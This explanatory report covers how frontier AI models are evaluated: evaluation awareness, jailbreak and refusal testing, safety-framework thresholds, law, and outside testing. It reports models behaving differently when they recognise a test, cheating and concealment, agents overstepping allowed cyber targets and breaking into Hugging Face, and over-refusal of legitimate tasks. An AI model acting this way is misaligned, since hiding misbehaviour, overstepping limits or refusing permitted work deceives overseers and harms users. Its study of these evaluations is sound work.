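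Replacing a saturated test can introduce a new bias. OpenAI's test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) uses attacks developed against its earlier models, so those models are almost certain to score badly. GPT-6 Astra therefore scored higher partly because of how OpenAI chose the attacks, although half of them came from an attacking system that OpenAI hadn't used in training.

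A model can also get a perfect score without answering the questions, as happened in Anthropic's bias testing in 2023. Anthropic's staff would have seen the problem immediately if they had reported the share of questions answered alongside the bias score.

Wintermute and colleagues guard against this by pairing the legitimate biology tasks with 46 tasks that conceal a hazard. Refusal rates on the two sets were closely correlated (0.91), and nearly every model refused the legitimate tasks more often than the hazardous ones. The models that would have looked most careful on the hazardous tasks alone were mostly refusing more tasks of both kinds.

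### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test might behave better during it, as people do when they know an inspector is watching. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use by showing them transcripts of both and asking which was which. They scored each model by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

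The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best. A 2025 study by Needham and colleagues found scores of up to 0.83 overall, and up to 0.95 on tasks where the model worked as an agent. The two studies used different transcripts and questions, so comparing their scores doesn't show how much recognition improved in a year.

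Both studies asked the models directly, which a normal test doesn't do. Other researchers count how often a model says unprompted that it may be in a test. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported a rate of 20.6% in an experimental model. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite a rise from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates are lower limits on how often models recognise a test, because a model can recognise one without mentioning it.

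Some testers have withheld results because the model seemed to know it was being tested. Anthropic didn't report full results from three extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often said that it was being tested, and Anthropic didn't trust its behaviour to be representative (quoted in Willison, 2025). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give any verdict on a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the tests.

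It is less clear how much recognition changes what models do. Some studies find a real effect:

- Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to make it less likely to say that it was in a test. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), this made harmful actions more likely in some scenarios designed to tempt it.
- Bharadwaj summarises a study by AISI and the research company Goodfire, which found that models look safer on tests when they state that they are being tested.

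Other results suggest that awareness of being tested usually has little effect on a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study that compared how often 25 models complied with requests when they thought they were being observed and when they thought they were not. The difference was above 1% in only five of them. Knecht and colleagues found in 2026 that models' saying they were aware of a test had little effect on how they behaved. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, but that this had only modest effects on its behaviour.

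These findings conflict less than they appear to. Knecht and colleagues studied what happens when a model writes that it is in a test, but a model may recognise a test without writing so. Anthropic's experiment with Sonnet 4.5 changed the model's internal activity directly, which comes closer to changing whether the model recognises a test. But the experiment may have changed other things too, so the extra harmful actions may not reflect how the model behaves with real users.

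A worst-case calculation shows roughly how much recognition could weaken a reassuring result. Suppose a model never misbehaves in 1,000 test runs. The one-sided 95% upper bound on its true rate of misbehaviour is then about 0.3%. If it recognised 80% of the tests, and would have behaved well in those regardless of how it usually behaves, only the other 200 runs are informative and the bound rises to 1.5%. If it recognised 98%, only 20 runs are informative and the bound is 14%. The studies that find small effects suggest that real tests are usually far from this worst case. But nobody can yet measure unspoken recognition well enough to know which figure to use, and Hobbhahn said it was unclear how much less informative tests had become.

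When a model may know it is being watched, bad results are more reliable than good ones, because a model that misbehaves under observation could well do so elsewhere. There are exceptions, since a model may also misbehave because it has concluded that nothing in the test is real. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment slightly reassuring, because they were obvious enough for OpenAI to detect. It said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

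If both good and bad behaviour count against a model, evaluators have few grounds for trusting it. METR argues that good behaviour in tests before release can't by itself show that a model is trustworthy, and that evaluators also need deep access to a company's internal systems.

### Two questions for any result

In November 2026, Batalis recommended asking two questions about any evaluation: "What did we actually measure? What claims does that support?" She learned them as a biochemistry student, when she and her colleagues discussed published papers and had to separate what an experiment had shown from what its authors wanted to conclude.

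These questions apply to a result in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible cyber task goes beyond the target it is allowed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time.

OpenAI measured how often two of its models overstepped in one kind of staged task. Unless the test was very small, the drop from 48% to 0% supports the claim that GPT-6 Astra is much less likely to overstep in tasks like these, but not the broader claim that it stays within its limits wherever people use it. OpenAI cautions in its system card that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings, and that readers should also consider the evidence on whether the model recognizes tests.

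AISI's simulations of its July incident gave a less favourable result the same month, with GPT-6 Astra doing worse than earlier OpenAI models. Both results can be correct because the situations were different, but someone who had taken the 0% as a general fact about GPT-6 Astra would have expected it to do better than the earlier models.

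## What do companies and governments do with the results?

The largest AI companies compare their test results with thresholds, which are named levels of ability. Once a model reaches a threshold, or the company can no longer rule out that it has, the company has to strengthen its safeguards or delay the release.

Suppose the bakery decides to block questions about dough in its shop app as soon as a model can coach a typical beginner to bake a decent loaf. A full trial with beginners takes months, so the bakery also picks a quiz score that will trigger the trial. It sets that score low because a new model could otherwise become a capable coach before anyone had checked. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls the level of ability a "critical capability level" and the warning score one kind of "alert threshold".

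When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind examines how close it is to the dangerous level. The company may then add safeguards or, if it judges that the model is still far from that level, change the alert threshold. Raising the threshold makes sense if the original was too cautious, but it also lets a company cancel a warning that its model has just triggered.

Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a low test score can help show that a model hasn't reached a capability threshold, but a high score doesn't establish that it has. OpenAI has therefore sometimes treated a model as past a threshold without direct evidence, because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached it.

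### What the thresholds cover

All three leading American companies have voluntary policies, and Anthropic and OpenAI have also written separate documents for regulators. The table compares the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, OpenAI's May 2026 governance framework, and Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework. The top two tiers in OpenAI's governance framework closely match the High and Critical levels in its voluntary policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), so the table uses those names.

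| Ability | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Significant help for people with basic technical training, or a substitute for scarce world-class specialists (chemical and biological only) | High: help for novices with known biological or chemical threats. Critical: help for experts with highly dangerous new ones, or doing the whole job without people | Help for groups with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale" (all four kinds of weapon) |
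| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High: removing bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks. Critical: exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or devising and carrying out new attacks on hardened targets, without human guidance | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Manipulation | No threshold | Exploratory, with no levels | One exploratory level: systematically and substantially changing beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts |

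OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before release for models it rates High, and also during development for those it rates Critical. Despite the gaps in its column, Anthropic covers cyberattacks and manipulation in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025 to meet legal requirements.

OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks comes closest to describing something a tester could observe. Google DeepMind defines its levels by expected harm, which no test measures directly. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. A company can be more precise, as Gupta and colleagues were in Amazon's study of four kinds of weapon. They set their criteria in advance and limited the scenarios to attacks aimed at 100 or more casualties.

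The companies also use different baselines to measure how much a model helps with weapons. OpenAI compares a novice's results with what was possible using the tools of 2021, while Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. For new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic compares against the best models of 2023. With a fixed baseline, a company can't argue that its new model adds no risk because last year's model was just as dangerous.

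Competitors' models can still affect the decision later, when a company judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind reasons that releasing a model probably adds little risk if an equally capable one with few safeguards is already public. Anthropic used to promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it replaced that policy with one that separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry (Anthropic, 2026). It argues that if careful developers pause and others don't, the least careful ones will set the pace.

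This reasoning can be right about a single release, but every company can use it about the others, and total risk can keep growing while each release adds only a little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the industry. Anthropic limits the problem somewhat by promising to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, must also approve it.

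### The split over manipulation

In 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind moved in opposite directions on persuasion. On 15 April OpenAI published a revised Preparedness Framework that no longer tracked it. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported that a danger now had to be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its usage rules, which restricted political campaigning, and by investigating misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that the revision as a whole divided safety experts. Some praised its clearer risk categories, while others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, voiced concerns.

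Persuasion fits these criteria badly because its effects on society are hard to measure and its effects on individuals usually fade. But a risk that is hard to measure can still be large, and a company that stops tracking it has less reason to develop better measurements.

On 22 September Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework because it was concerned that people could misuse models with powerful manipulative abilities to change beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the company said it had developed new tests that included human participants. It published nine experiments with people the following March.

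OpenAI and Google DeepMind now take more similar approaches to harmful manipulation. OpenAI's 2026 governance framework includes it, and both companies call their approach exploratory. The main remaining difference is that Google DeepMind has defined a dangerous level and OpenAI hasn't. Google DeepMind hasn't said, however, how large a change in beliefs would count as "substantial". OpenAI argues that monitoring after release is often a better defence than testing before it.

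OpenAI has a good argument about influence operations, because these depend on accounts and audiences, and a company can learn more about those from real use than from a simulation. The argument is weaker for private persuasion, because a model that talks one person into a bad investment may leave no suspicious pattern for a monitor to find.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. It also requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Companies can show that they comply by following the accompanying code of practice. Its signatories must assess four systemic risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control over a model. As Stelling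 and colleagues explain, signatories must also give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria.

In the United States, OpenAI and Anthropic cite California's SB 53 in their compliance documents. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and they can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. It largely lets companies choose their own tests and thresholds. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers help with CBRN weapons, some harmful actions that models take without meaningful human oversight, and models that escape their developers' control. The definition does not cover manipulation.

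Anthropic and OpenAI don't track manipulation in their voluntary policies, but both cover it in the documents they wrote for regulators. The European code is therefore probably a large part of why OpenAI brought the category back. However, a company's legal duty to follow its own framework is only as strict as that framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation in California. Many of the promises they examined included phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate".

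### Results that changed a decision

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, called ASL-3 protections, because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The protections include filters for dangerous requests, with exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report ways around the filters, and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve these protections.

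The threshold worked as intended, since Anthropic accepted the extra cost of safeguards without waiting for proof of danger. It may have acted early, because the Active Site trial that summer found no clear benefit for novices using models from the same period. But the trial was too imprecise to show that the safeguards were unnecessary.

OpenAI's first Critical rating had wider consequences. On 7 August 2026, the company decided that it couldn't rule out, on early evidence, that Astra (later released as GPT-6 Astra) had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It extended its monitoring to all internal use of the model with tools. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold, partly because the model had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release.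 Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's most advanced cyber features at first.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the early evidence about Astra and the break-in at Hugging Face as reasons for OpenAI's slowdown, so it is hard to say what the company would have done after a worrying test alone. After the break-in, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. It held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. The new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

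SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused to help evade DNA suppliers' checks, which led to a smaller and faster change. SecureBio got access on 26 October and reported its first findings four days later. OpenAI supplied a revised version on 6 November. The revision had a perfect refusal rate, but SecureBio tested it with the same benchmark that had revealed the problem, so the result is only limited evidence about other kinds of request.

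The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the Chinese company Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal reduced the improvement by only about a sixth. Moonshot later released the model's weights. A change to training is harder for users to remove than a filter, but 81% is still a high score, and someone with the weights could train the model further. It isn't clear whether a test result prompted Moonshot to remove the material.

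Governments have mostly used results to warn and advise. The British government didn't set up AISI as a regulator, so a worrying AISI result doesn't automatically stop a release. After the Zero Energy test, the NCSC used the findings to urge organisations to improve their defences. This can help even if the company releases the model, as long as organisations have time to act.

### Who tests independently, and who pays?

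Anthropic names AISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and METR among its outside testers. Outside testers normally use an API, an interface that lets other software send requests to a model. They can ask many questions and study the answers, but they can't see how the company trained the model or what happens inside it. In October 2026, METR had much broader, employee-level access at Anthropic.

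SecureBio's access to GPT-6.2 Astra fell between these, since it could compare versions with different safeguards. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio kept control of its methods. SecureBio had 18 days with the model before delivering its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. That was enough time to run existing benchmarks but not a laboratory trial.

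Taxpayers fund the two government institutes, donors fund METR, and Anthropic pays Accenture. Anthropic also says it may fund other outside evaluations, as it offered to do in its July 2024 call. Even a tester that takes no fee may hesitate to criticise a company whose permission it needs to test the next model. A legal right of access would reduce this pressure, whoever paid for the testing.

Anthropic's rules for reviewers of its risk reports address some of these conflicts. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the staff it assigns to the review can't have close personal relationships with anyone there. Reviewers see an almost complete version of the report and may publish their disagreements. But Anthropic only has to arrange an outside review if its trust requests one, or if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has passed the company's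 threshold for automating AI research. A model could pass both weapons thresholds without triggering this requirement.

### Should companies judge their own models?

A company that sets its own threshold usually also chooses the tests, interprets the results and loses money if it delays a release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally make the final decision, and OpenAI's leadership can reject the advice of its internal safety group. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, credits the framework's latest version with several improvements but criticises it for relying on internal judgement with "limited external accountability".

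Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Seven of the 12 companies got no credit for internal audits. A company that matched its best peer on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have fixed much of the weakness with known solutions. The scores measure written promises rather than conduct, and several companies have since revised their frameworks.

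Companies can also rewrite their own rules. Anthropic's policy has had nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May. Revisions can improve a policy as the company learns more, but outsiders have trouble telling whether a change improves or weakens the policy when the company also benefits from it.

Companies can reply that they alone have both the models and the expertise. They can test a model during training, which matters because Astra's abilities created risks inside OpenAI before the public could use it. They also know best how to get strong performance from their models, and they can revise a threshold faster than a legislature can. An outside body with little technical skill might keep enforcing a poor test for years after models had made it obsolete.

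This is a strong case for involving companies in the testing, but a weaker one for letting them decide whether they have passed. Outsiders also have knowledge that companies lack. OpenAI says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and SecureBio found a weakness within four days of getting access to an OpenAI model.

The companies accept much of this in principle. Anthropic writes that third parties should probably decide which developers must show that their systems are safe, and whether those developers' arguments are good enough. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to strengthen public institutions so that they can evaluate models before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes that developers produce structured safety documentation before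 continuing any major training run that uses reinforcement learning. Such documents would give an outside judge something specific to dispute, but the decision would be independent only if the judge had the power to delay a model.

Even without new laws, companies could let outside testers publish their judgement of whether a model has crossed a threshold before it is released. SecureBio's public summary on GPT-6.2 Astra appeared on 2 December, 15 days after the model's release.
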